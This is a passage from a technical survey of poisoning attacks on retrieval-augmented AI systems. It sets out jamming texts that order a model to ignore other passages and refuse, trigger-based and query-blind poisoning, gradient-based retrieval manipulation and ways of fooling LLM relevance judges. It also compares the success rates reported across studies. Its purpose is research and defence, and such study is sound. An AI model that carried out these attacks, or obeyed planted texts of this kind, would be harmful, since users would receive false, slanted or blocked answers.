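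The gap also comes partly from how each study counted success. Qian counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. Zou and colleagues counted any reply that contained the chosen answer, and under that looser rule the same PoisonedRAG run scored 64.3% instead of 48.2%. Using a different model to answer the questions probably explains little of the gap, since Zou and colleagues also reached 97% with a Llama 2 model of the same size. Judging by a model can sometimes raise the figure. Zhang and colleagues used a judge that checked only whether the reply contained the false answer, and for one-text PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO it gave 69%, compared with 58% from string matching and 73% from a human check.

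The fourth column is a poor guide to which attack is strongest. CorruptRAG-AS reached 89% to 97% in its inventors' tests but only 47% to 58% when Lu and colleagues ran it on the same data set. Lu and colleagues used smaller readers and a different retriever, corpus and judge, so the cause of the gap is hard to identify. AuthChain was steadier, reaching 80% to 83% in their tests. The readers are also old by now, as the newest large model in the four papers is a DeepSeek-V3 release from March 2025. All of these experiments send the retriever's top results straight to the reader, which favours the attacker, because success rates fall when a reranker is added or when the corpus holds more good passages on the subject.

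## Poisoning that blocks answers, waits for a trigger or slants opinion

The attacks in PoisonedRAG and its successors are designed to produce one false answer to one known question. But a restaurant owner with bad reviews may only want an assistant to stop summarising them, and a company's rival may want to spoil every answer that mentions the company. These aims change what a planted text has to do and make success harder to measure. Language models often decline to answer even without an attack, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the rate before the attack.

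### Blocking an answer

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes an attack called jamming, in which a single planted text makes a system decline a question it could otherwise answer. In the laptop example, the assistant would still receive four passages consistent with 30 days but would reply that it lacks the information. Unlike a false answer, this refusal would give the customer no claim to check against the returns page.

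The planted text has the same two parts as in PoisonedRAG. The question comes first, to get the text retrieved, and the second part brings about the refusal. The retriever fetched more than 97% of these texts for their own question and none for the other test questions. The researchers produced the second part in three ways:

- **Planted order:** the text tells the reader to ignore the other passages and decline.
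- **Discouraging passage:** GPT-4 writes a short text suggesting that the answer is unavailable or keeps changing.
- **Optimised string:** a search by trial and error finds 50 tokens that make the system decline, usually without forming readable prose.

The attacker can search for the optimised string without knowing anything about the retriever or reader. In each round, the attacker picks one of the string's 50 positions, tries 32 random tokens there and asks the system the question with each version in the corpus. The attacker keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to the desired refusal. The average search took 160 rounds, or about 5,000 queries, for one blocking text. The system has to index each new version before the attacker can test it, which would be slow and conspicuous on most real services.

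The table gives the share of Natural Questions items that each variant blocked when Contriever was the retriever. The ranges cover six open reader models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Reason for refusing that the attacker aimed for | Planted order | Discouraging passage | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | 73–87% | 20–53% | 34–67% |
| An answer could be harmful | 21–82% | 11–33% | 42–73% |
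| An answer could be misleading | 22–61% | 8–39% | 35–67% |

Orders work best when they call for a refusal that the developer has already approved. Under the system's standing instructions, the reader had to say "I don't know" if it could not answer, so an order to give that reply was not unusual. These rates count only questions that the system answered before the attack. A separate control showed that the refusals came from the content of the planted text, not from the loss of the passage it displaced.

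The optimised strings work much less well on readers they were not optimised for. When Shafran and colleagues tested strings made for one of the six readers on another, the strings blocked at most 19% of the questions. On eight larger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they blocked at most 13%. Optimising strings directly against a model blocked three of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini, one for GPT-4o and three for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Retrieving more legitimate text also weakened the attack. As the number of retrieved passages rose from three to ten, the success rate fell from 72% to 26% with one reader, but only from 60% to 51% with another.

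A model trained to be cautious may be easier to block. Of three 7-billion-parameter models the researchers compared, Llama 2 had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of model safety, and was the most vulnerable to jamming. A possible explanation is that training a model to decline risky requests also makes it more likely to decline harmless ones, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

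Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) later tested all three variants in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using RSB, a shared benchmark of 13 poisoning attacks. With GPT-4o-mini answering, orders blocked answers to 85% of Natural Questions items, discouraging passages 87% and optimised strings 59%. Discouraging passages had been the weakest variant in the original study.

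The number of planted texts probably explains much of the change. Shafran and colleagues planted one per question, which limits F1 to 0.33. RSB reports an F1 of 0.83 for the discouraging passages on Natural Questions and 1.0 on HotpotQA, and a score of 1.0 requires five planted texts per question. As in the main PoisonedRAG experiment, the 87% therefore reflects displacement as well as persuasion.

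### Waiting for a trigger

Each blocking text targets one question. To damage a brand, an attacker needs a text that the retriever fetches for every question that names the brand, and preferably for no others. The word or phrase that sets off the attack is called the trigger.

Simply repeating the trigger in the planted text isn't enough. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, tried this and found that the text never reached the top-k. They instead collect *n* ordinary questions, make a copy of each with the trigger *t* added, and use the retriever's gradients to swap tokens in the planted text *P*. The search minimises

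$$L(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\,s(q_j, P) - s(q_j \oplus t,\, P)\,\big]$$

where *s* is the similarity score. The loss falls when *P* scores higher for questions with the trigger and lower for the same questions without it. If *s* is the dot product, the sum simplifies. Writing *E* for the embedding,

$$L(P) = -\,E(P)\cdot d, \qquad d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\,E(q_j \oplus t) - E(q_j)\,\big]$$

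Here *d* is the average shift that the trigger causes in a question's embedding. The search moves the planted text's embedding as far as it can in that direction. The rest of the questions' content largely cancels out, so one text can work for many different questions that contain the trigger.

In the main experiments, the researchers planted one such text, containing an instruction to refuse, in MS-MARCO. They tested the triggers "iPhone", "Netflix" and "Spotify" on questions that naturally contained them. The retriever missed the planted text for at most 9% of the questions. The table averages the refusal rates over the three triggers.

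| Reader | Refusals without attack | Refusals with attack | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 95% | 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 83% | 71 |
| Gemma-2B | 51% | 91% | 40 |
| Gemma-7B | 55% | 77% | 23 |

The two Gemma models declined to answer about half of the questions even without an attack, so the 77% success rate for Gemma-7B overstates the effect of the planted text.

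BadRAG, another attack from 2024, also starts from a fixed trigger and differs from Phantom mainly in the loss it minimises. Its planted text is meant to activate the language model's safeguards, for example by claiming that the passages contain private information.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, reverse the procedure by optimising the trigger itself. They look for a short string that, when someone adds it to any question, moves the question's embedding away from ordinary questions and towards other questions containing the same string. With *μ*₁ to *μ*_C as the centres of the clusters that ordinary questions form, the main part of the objective is

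$$\min_{t}\; -\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t)-\mu_i\rVert \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t)-\bar{E}(t)\rVert$$

The first term rewards distance from the ordinary clusters. The second penalises spread around *Ē*(*t*), the average embedding of the questions with the trigger, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The attacker plants entries containing the same trigger, so they land in the same remote region, where there are few legitimate entries to retrieve instead. In tests on a driving agent, planted entries filled all the retrieved slots in 80% of cases, compared with 57% without the first term and 63% without the second.

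Across three kinds of agent, the planted entries filled every retrieval slot in 81% of cases on average, and the attack had its intended final effect in 63%. The average success rate of above 80% in the paper's summary matches the retrieval figure, not the figure for the final effect.

### Why Phantom scored zero in an independent test

The RSB researchers adapted all three trigger attacks to make a question-answering system refuse to answer. By default they ranked texts by cosine similarity, and they repeated some tests with the dot product.

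| Attack | Natural Questions, cosine | Natural Questions, dot product | MS-MARCO, cosine | MS-MARCO, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 99% | 99% | 100% | not reported |
| BadRAG | 35% | 81% | 6% | 72% |
| Phantom | 0% | 97% | 0% | 97% |

Switching the retriever's similarity measure to the dot product takes Phantom from complete failure to near-complete success. Its retrieval F1 on Natural Questions also rises from 0 to 0.95, so the failure happens during retrieval, before the reader model processes anything. The researchers suggest that the dot product gives an attacker more room to optimise because it does not normalise the embeddings.

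Suppose an ordinary question has the embedding (1, 0) and adding the trigger moves it to (1, 0.5). The shift *d* is (0, 0.5), so the attacker moves the planted text's embedding in that direction, to (0, 3). An honest passage on the subject is at (1, 0.2). With the trigger, the planted text has the higher dot product with the question, 1.5 to 1.1. Without the trigger, the planted text scores 0 and the honest passage scores 1, as the attacker wants. Under cosine similarity, the planted text scores lower even with the trigger, 0.45 to 0.96, and lengthening its embedding would not help.

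Phantom's loss compares the planted text's scores with and without the trigger but doesn't compare them with other passages' scores. A text can therefore respond to the trigger as intended and still rank too low to be retrieved. AgentPoison avoids this because its trigger turns the question's embedding toward that of the planted text.

Phantom's 0% therefore applies to one type of system and is not a general refutation. Chaudhari and colleagues also prepared a text on Contriever and planted it in NVIDIA's ChatRTX without knowing which retriever that product used. The text ranked first for a question about the Xbox. They demonstrated this with only one trigger, so the result is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on ChatRTX.

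AgentPoison's 99% score applies once the trigger string is in the user's question, and doesn't show how the string would get there. People type "Netflix" into questions on their own, but they have little reason to type a string that an algorithm chose for its unusual embedding. The RSB researchers left out another attack, PR-Attack, because it requires the attacker to insert a trigger into the user's question, and AgentPoison has much the same problem.

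Some of the remaining successes in RSB may not have been caused by the attacks. With ANCE, a different retriever, BadRAG and Phantom each scored 35% on Natural Questions even though ANCE fetched almost none of their planted texts. The researchers noticed that adding trigger words often made the model say it didn't know, so they removed such questions from the default test. That removal may not have carried over to ANCE, which finds different passages. BadRAG's 35% with the default retriever is more credible because planted texts did reach the model.

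Jamming and the trigger attacks did poorly when the corpus contained more correct passages. After the researchers added five correct passages for each Natural Questions item, the success rates of all six attacks fell to 5% or less under cosine similarity.

### Slanting an opinion

Many questions have no single right answer. A customer might ask whether an extended warranty is worth buying, and an attacker who sells warranties would want a favourable reply. The PoisonedRAG experiments searched replies for a chosen string, but that test would miss most of the slant here, because a reply can recommend the warranty in many ways or merely leave out the objections.

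One way to measure a slant is to have a person or a model label each answer's stance *σ* as +1 for favourable, 0 for neutral and −1 for unfavourable. The average shift over *M* questions is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\,\sigma(\text{answer}_i\ \text{after}) - \sigma(\text{answer}_i\ \text{before})\,\big]$$

If four of ten neutral answers become favourable and the others stay the same, the shift is 0.4. Models can answer an open question differently each time, so a fair test needs a second run without the attack to show how much the stance varies on its own.

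FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, two attacks from 2025, are designed to slant opinion, and Topic-FlipRAG does this across a whole topic. The attacker can take passages that argue one side and raise their ranking, so the reader receives a one-sided selection. None of the passages has to contain a false statement, so a fact-checker might find nothing to correct.

Researchers disagree about how much access these attacks need. *RIPRAG* (2025), a paper on attacks that use only a system's outputs, describes Topic-FlipRAG as essentially a white-box method because it optimises its texts with the gradients of an open-source retriever. But an attacker can run such a retriever on their own computer, without access to the target system's parameters, and hope that the texts also rank well in the target system. RSB excluded both opinion attacks because their results depend closely on the topics of the questions,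 so its figures cannot be used to check the size of the stance shift independently.

Phantom's experiments measured opinion more crudely. With "Amazon", "LeBron James" and "Xbox" as triggers, the attack produced hostile answers for 80% to 96% of the questions across four readers, compared with 0% without it. For two of the readers, the attack worked reliably only with an additional string optimised against the model itself.

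These rates come from planted text that ordered the model to be negative and to open by saying it hated the brand or person. Almost any user would notice such an answer. The experiment is good evidence that planted text can change an answer's tone, but it measured how often the model followed an explicit order. A subtle slant built from selective evidence could succeed more or less often.

### When the attacker doesn't know the question

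A trigger attack has to know one word of the question. A query-blind attack, which knows none of it, has to guess the subject and produce a text that ranks well for whatever people ask about it. For a set of possible questions *F*, its success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_F = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{q \in F} \mathbf{1}\,[\,s(q,P) > \tau_k(q)\,]\; a(q)$$

where *τ*ₖ(*q*) is the score a text must beat to enter the top-k for question *q*, and *a*(*q*) is the chance that the reader then follows it. A PoisonedRAG text has to pass one such threshold and begins with the very question that sets it. A query-blind text has to pass many, each set by different competing passages. A text about laptop returns in general may rank fairly well for ten questions and still miss the top five for all of them.

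*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* presents DirtyRAG, an attack of this kind that uses a language model to write the planted passages. The attacker specifies the message in a prompt and needs no access to the target system's inner workings. The paper argues that attacks tailored to a question are unrealistic because the attacker would have to watch conversations as they happen, write a text and get it indexed in time. If so, a delay before new documents become searchable would stop them.

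This criticism is too strong for PoisonedRAG, which lost little effectiveness when Zou and colleagues had the questions reworded. It applies much better to the optimised strings in jamming, each tuned to one exact combination of question and passages. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the questions, the retriever still fetched the planted text for roughly 60% to 80% of the new versions, but the attack blocked answers to only 2% to 16%.

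Those two results suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the question's wording loses roughly a tenth of the successes with a plain false statement and most of the effect with a finely tuned string. Neither result covers a fully query-blind attack, since in both cases the attacker still knew what the question meant. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether a single text could block a whole class of different questions.

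## Making a text rank higher than it deserves

Anyone with something to promote can gain from a higher rank, even if the text contains nothing false. In the laptop example, suppose a seller's page about extended warranties scores 0.62 for the customer's question about returns. It ranks seventh, below the six legitimate passages, so it never reaches the reader. If the seller rewords the page without changing its claims and its score rises to 0.86, the page ranks first and the passage scoring 0.70 drops out.

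How hard it is to gain those 0.24 points depends on how the system computes its scores.

### Repeating keywords

Older search engines score a text by the words it shares with the question, and many current systems still do this alongside comparing embeddings. The usual formula is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It adds up a contribution from each word *t* in the question:

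$$\text{BM25}(q,c)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\;\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|c|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in chunk *c*, |*c*| is the chunk's length and *L* is the average chunk length in the corpus. The weight idf(*t*) is larger for rarer words. The settings *k*₁ and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75, and *k*₁ is unrelated to the *k* in top-k.

For a chunk of average length, the fraction simplifies to 2.2*f* / (*f* + 1.2). A word contributes 1.00 times its weight if it occurs once, 1.38 if it occurs twice, 1.57 for three occurrences and 1.96 for ten. The second occurrence adds 0.38, the tenth adds 0.02, and the multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word is repeated. Repetition also makes the chunk longer, which lowers the contribution of every word in it. An author therefore gains more from using each of the question's words once, especially the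 rare ones, than from repeating one of them.

It is hard to write a single text that ranks well for many questions under BM25, a keyword-based scoring method. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) searched for 50-token texts with the highest possible BM25 scores across whole groups of questions. The search produced texts that repeated one token, such as "what" 50 times. They planted 50 of these texts, and none reached the top 20 for any test question.

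BM25 protects much less when the attacker knows the question. As a control, *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) used texts that repeated the question's words, and these texts became top results under BM25.

### What embedding models reward

Dense retrievers, which compare embeddings, can match a text to a question that uses different words. They also have biases that an author can exploit without any computation. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured these biases on 250 factual questions, using pairs of documents that differed in one respect. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the relevant sentence first, repeated the subject's name or spelled it exactly as the question did.

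The preference for short texts probably arises because a single list of numbers has to represent the whole document, so each unrelated sentence dilutes the relevant part. An honest returns page that also covers delivery and repairs is at a disadvantage against a two-sentence page about returning laptops.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases. One document repeated the subject's name and added a sentence about it that didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer, but with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher for only 0.4% to 8.0% of the questions. The test is harsh, since a real returns page would mostly stay on its subject, but it shows that a high score is weak evidence that a text contains an answer. When the researchers added a false answer to the first document, the retrievers still ranked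 it above the one with the true answer every time. GPT-4o models that read it answered less accurately than with no document.

Repetition keeps helping for longer with embedding models than with BM25. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted the question at the start of randomly chosen passages. With BGE-base, a widely used embedding model, a passage with one copy of the question ranked first in the whole corpus for 0.4% of questions. Two copies raised this to 9.3% and three to 17.5%. The other four embedding models showed the same pattern, reaching 12% to 20% with three copies.

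An advertiser can also add text to a passage that already ranks well. Tamber and Lin put an unrelated sentence at the front of the top-scoring passage for each question, and the altered passages still reached the top five for 33% to 66% of questions, depending on the model. With BGE-base, moving the sentence to the end raised the figure from 34% to 60%, which is consistent with the bias towards early matches.

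### Moving an embedding step by step

Zhong and colleagues' main attack, like the white-box version of PoisonedRAG a year later, swaps words with the help of the retriever's gradients. It adapts HotFlip, a method that other researchers had developed in 2018 for fooling text classifiers. Words are either present or absent, so an attacker can't nudge them gradually as one might adjust the colours in an image. HotFlip gets around this by estimating what each possible replacement would do. If the token at one position has the input vector *e* and a candidate replacement has *e*′, the change in the similarity score *s* is approximately

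$$\Delta s \approx (e' - e)\cdot \nabla_{e}\, s$$

The gradient ∇*ₑs* gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in *e*. One multiplication then estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would change the score. The attacker computes the exact score for the candidates with the highest estimates, keeps the best replacement and moves to another position. Zhong and colleagues started from an ordinary passage of 50 tokens and did this 5,000 times.

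The same procedure can aim at many questions at once. With the dot product as the score, the average over *n* sample questions simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E(q_j)\cdot E(P) \;=\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}E(q_j)\Big)\cdot E(P) \;=\; \bar{q}\cdot E(P)$$

where *E* is the embedding and *P* the planted text. The attacker only has to move *P* towards *q̄*, the centre of the questions, and once *q̄* is known, aiming at a thousand questions takes no more work than aiming at one. If the questions are too varied for one centre to represent, the attacker sorts them into clusters and prepares a text for each.

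The table shows how often at least one planted text reached the top 20 for unseen Natural Questions items.

| Retriever | 1 planted text | 10 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

The rate was at least 50% for every retriever in the main experiments with 500 planted texts, which made up less than 0.02% of the corpus. To test whether the texts could also carry a message, the researchers fixed a conspiracy slogan at the start of each and optimised only the rest. With Contriever, ten of these texts reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions, so including a message makes the texts somewhat less likely to be retrieved.

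### GASLITE: from one question to a whole subject

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, improved this search in three ways. Their attack, GASLITE, replaces several tokens per round instead of one. It averages the gradient over many slightly altered versions of the text, which makes the estimates more reliable. It also checks that the finished text splits back into the same tokens when a system reads it, because earlier attacks often lost much of their effect when the tokens changed. Each planted text is a fixed message followed by 100 optimised tokens.

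They tested nine retrievers on MS-MARCO, with three levels of knowledge about the questions.

| What the attacker has | Planted texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | ranked first for all questions tested, on all nine retrievers |
| Sample questions on one subject | 10 | top ten for more than half of the unseen questions, on six of nine retrievers |
| Sample questions on every subject | 100 | top ten for 5% to 20% of the unseen questions, on most retrievers |

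The middle row is closest to what an advertiser or a propagandist would want. People word their questions about a company or a public figure in many ways, but the questions share a subject, so their embeddings lie fairly close together and a few planted texts can cover them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also promoted an invented phone brand. They added 200 passages praising competing phones to the corpus and generated 150 questions that phone buyers might ask. They used half of the questions to optimise ten versions of an advertisement for the retriever E5, and tested them on the other half. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results for the test questions. The optimised versions did so for 76% of them, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone, of which the corpus had about 115,000.

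To test the effect on answers, the researchers loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application people can run on their own computers, and added ten hostile texts prepared for the MS-MARCO dataset. They then asked 20 questions about Harry. At least one hostile text reached the language model for 65% of the questions, but only 35% of the answers turned negative.

Many of the earlier experiments used Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif found unusually easy to attack. When they filled the space after an unrelated toxic message with copies of the question, the text reached the top ten for 96% of questions on Contriever, but for only 31% to 59% on seven of the other eight retrievers. PoisonedRAG's passages should do better than that on other retrievers because they are on the right subject, but their retrieval rates of 89% to 100% on Contriever may not carry over.

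Newer retrievers built on large language models look safer in some tests. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports a HotFlip attack with 50 planted texts aimed at general questions. At least one planted text reached the top 20 for 89% to 99.5% of questions on Contriever, but for only 0% to 44% on six newer models. Qwen3, one of the six, never exceeded 11%. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to target a single subject, a small Qwen3 model was about as vulnerable as the average older retriever. Part of the newer models' apparent safety therefore seems to come from HotFlip being a weaker attack than GASLITE, and from general questions being harder to target than a single subject.

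### Why the dot product gives an attacker more room

Suppose a question about returning a laptop has the embedding (1, 0) and a question about delivery times has (0, 1). An honest passage about returns is at (0.9, 0.3), and one about delivery is at (0.3, 0.9). An attacker wants a single text to rank first for both questions, so they move it to (2, 2), which is halfway between the questions in direction and further from the origin.

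| Measure | Planted text, either question | Honest passage, its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The planted text ranks first for both questions under the dot product, but for neither under cosine similarity. With the dot product, a long enough embedding vector can in principle outrank every honest passage for any question less than 90 degrees from it. With cosine similarity, the vector's length doesn't matter, and no direction is close to both of these questions. If the questions were only 60 degrees apart, a text halfway between them would score 0.87 for each. This is one reason it is much easier to make a planted text rank highly for questions on one narrow subject than for questions on all subjects.

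Attackers can change an embedding only through the words they choose, so the model limits how long they can make it. On Contriever, GASLITE found texts whose average dot product with the target question was 3.45, compared with 1.41 for texts stuffed with copies of that question. The embeddings of GASLITE's texts had lengths far outside the normal range. Other dot-product models resisted such lengthening, and Ben-Tov and Sharif couldn't say why.

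Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes this advantage, but E5, which uses cosine similarity and so ignores length, was still easier to attack than MiniLM, which does the same. E5's embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts have high similarity, and a text near the middle of that range is close to many questions. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports a strong correlation between crowding and vulnerability to planted texts on MS-MARCO. Its experiments also indicate that reducing crowding alone doesn't make a retriever robust, so crowding may not cause the vulnerability.

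### Hubs

Researchers call a text, image or other item a hub if it is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many questions. For a set of questions *F*, one can count how often the system retrieves item *x*:

$$N_k(x) = \sum_{q\in F}\mathbf{1}\,[\,x\in R_k(q)\,]$$

If a shop's assistant answers 1,000 questions from 10,000 chunks and retrieves five each time, the average chunk is retrieved 0.5 times. A hub might be retrieved hundreds of times. Some hubs arise by accident, because high-dimensional spaces tend to contain points that are close to many others. An attacker can also make a hub by optimising a text to sit near the centre of many questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), a paper on detecting hubs, distinguishes universal hubs, which appear for nearly every question, from hubs that dominate one subject.

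In the most extreme example, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered one image so that it ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions (*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*). The unaltered image that ranked first most often did so for 102 captions. Attacks that use text are much weaker. A hundred texts made with the GASLITE attack typically reached the top ten for at most a fifth of general questions. An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but can change a text only by swapping one word for another.

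### The attacker needs the right model, but not always its parameters

Texts optimised for one retriever rarely work on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% even between two versions of Contriever. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports rates below 1% for every pairing of eight retrievers.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a small test on a store of 156,777 technical documents belonging to a network security vendor. Planted texts were never retrieved when the attacker prepared them for general security material, using a different embedding model from the store's. After the attacker switched to the store's own model, planted texts ranked first or second in all three scenarios. The first attempt used both the wrong model and the wrong writing style, so it is unclear which mattered more.

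Keeping the parameters secret doesn't prevent an attack if the attacker can use the same embedding service. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for text optimisation, includes an attack on an OpenAI embedding model available to outsiders only through an API. The researchers used 61 questions about Harry Potter to prepare the attack texts and 62 others to test them. Across this model and E5, the texts ranked in the top ten search results from MS-MARCO for 72% to 76% of the test questions. This is strong evidence that secret parameters are a weak defence, though the test covered only one subject.

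Gupta's experiments also use only similarity scores. The search starts from 256 characters of punctuation and spaces, changes one character at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. It rejects any string containing a word from the question. After 50,000 attempts per question, the strings scored higher on average than the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations of data set and retriever. In 28 of the 35, the median string ranked first in the corpus. The strings looked like random typing and contained no message, so they can push evidence out of the search results but can't mislead a reader on their own. They were less successful against ColBERTv2, a retriever that keeps a separate embedding for each token instead of one for the whole text.

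### Language models as judges of relevance

Some systems ask a language model to grade how well each candidate passage fits the question. Researchers also use language models instead of people to judge relevance when they evaluate search engines. The model processes the question and the passage together, so it could plausibly notice when a passage only repeats the question.

Models differ in how easily an inserted question fools them. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that a judge with a basic prompt labelled about 26% of passages made of random words "perfectly relevant" once the question was inserted. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes a similar test with real passages that both people and language models had marked as irrelevant. With the question placed in front, a Gemma model labelled most of them perfectly relevant, while Mistral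 and Qwen models were fairly robust. GPT-4o was more robust still in Tamber and Lin's experiments, never giving the top score to a random passage even when the question was inserted three times.

GPT-4o was much more lenient when the passage was relevant and the inserted text wasn't. Tamber and Lin put one unrelated sentence at the start of passages that answered the question, and GPT-4o gave 53% of them the top score of 3 and 98% at least a 2. Llama 3.1, a smaller model, gave 23% the top score. These grades are defensible because the passages still contained the answer, but a judge that grades only relevance will let an advertisement or a false statement through if the rest of the passage is useful. Attacks on trained rerankers exploit some of the same weaknesses.

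### Language models as choosers among sources

After an AI system retrieves several sources, their owners still compete to appear early and often in its answer. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting content to make it more prominent in AI-written answers. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as adding statistics, quoting experts or adopting a more confident tone. In the research that introduced the term, such edits increased the number of words an answer devoted to a source.

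*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested these edits on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendations and factual questions. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a document after the edit, since an answer can discuss a source at length without recommending it. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. The largest, 0.36 places for retail products, came from adding a summary written for language models at the top of the description. A confident tone moved retail products up by 0.11 places, which wasn't significant. Adding statistics moved sources on debate questions back by 0.80 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit produced a significant gain.

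A document's position in the input mattered far more. When the researchers moved an unedited document to the top of the list that GPT-4o-mini read, the model cited it 2.77 places earlier for retail products and 0.70 to 1.89 places earlier in the other five domains. They assigned this position by hand, so the test doesn't measure how easily someone could get a high retrieval rank. Rising from seventh to first would put the warranty seller's page in the model's input, and in the best position.

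Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, found somewhat larger effects from rewriting. They edited 729 descriptions, mostly of products, and asked a language model to rank each one in a list of seven to ten items. To remove the effect of position, they shuffled each list ten times and took the median rank. Their measure divides the number of places gained by the largest possible gain:

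$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{L-1}$$

where *r* is the item's rank and *L* is now the length of the list. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the gain converted into places in a list of ten.

| Edit | Gain | Places in a list of ten | Items newly moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text, tested repeatedly on the ranker | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
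| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Confident tone | 0.083 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Added text optimised with the ranker's gradients | 0.013–0.031 | 0.1–0.3 | 0–10% |

The last row is surprising because those attackers had the ranking model's parameters. But they didn't know the exact instructions the test system gave the model, and their tuned strings mostly stopped working when the instructions changed. Ordinary persuasive prose was less affected.

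The two benchmarks give conflicting results on whether rewriting works, even though they share many edits. The choice of model explains part of the gap, since GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence of the four language models Nimase and colleagues tested, and no edit gained more than 0.099 on it. The requests may explain more. Nimase and colleagues used generic ones, "I am looking for a" followed by a type of product, which give the model little reason to prefer one item to another except how well its seller describes it.

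Details of the testing procedure can also matter more than the choice of edit. When Nimase and colleagues scored one attack's finished texts with their own procedure instead of the attack's original script, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05.

### When competitors do the same

If an answer cites all *n* sources, their positions always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. One source can move up only if others move down, so when everyone edits their source, the average gain is zero. In experiments by Puerto and colleagues, the average gain per adopter for the two most successful edits fell steadily as more documents used the same edit, and approached zero when all of them did.

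In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to look at the competing documents and choose a combination of edits that would make a document stand out among them. For each question, the researchers measured the share of the answer that cited each of five sources, giving more weight to early sentences, so an average source would have 20%.

| Edit to the target document | No competitors edited | Average as 0% to 80% of the documents are competitors' rewrites |
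|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Added statistics | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Best earlier automated method | 28.0% | 25.2% |
| Edits chosen to suit the competition | 32.6% | 29.9% |

The figures are for one of the two answering models, gpt-oss-120b. Unedited pages lose share as others optimise theirs. When four of the five documents were competitors' rewrites, every edit in a single style left its document with less than the 20% share an unedited page had at the start. The method that adapts to its competitors kept most of its advantage, losing 11.4% of its share over the whole range.

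That advantage depends on having better tools than everyone else. The competitors in this experiment combined edits at random, added quotations or used an older automated method. If all five used the new method, their average share would still be 20%.

The method also changed what the documents said. A language model graded how faithful each answer was to the original sources, and the score fell from 8.29 without rewriting to 4.90 with it. Sourirajan and colleagues note that this measure can't separate invented content from accurate additions. Even so, competition for prominence seems to reward pages that drift from their original content, including pages whose owners never meant to deceive anyone.

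Most of this research starts with documents that have already reached the reader. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment that includes the search stages, found that results from earlier benchmarks don't readily carry over to a full pipeline. A warranty page ranked seventh gains nothing from a more confident tone unless the new wording also raises its retrieval score above 0.70.

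## Why success rates fall in fuller pipelines

Most experiments that report high success rates use a short pipeline. The researchers insert each planted text whole, and the retriever passes the five best matches straight to the reader model. Many deployed systems also split documents into chunks and rerank the candidates. A well-kept corpus may also hold several correct passages on a subject where a benchmark holds one. Each of these differences can cause a planted text to fail.

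A reranker adds a middle factor to the earlier estimate for a single planted text:

$$\text{ASR} \approx P(\text{candidate}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{candidate}) \times a$$

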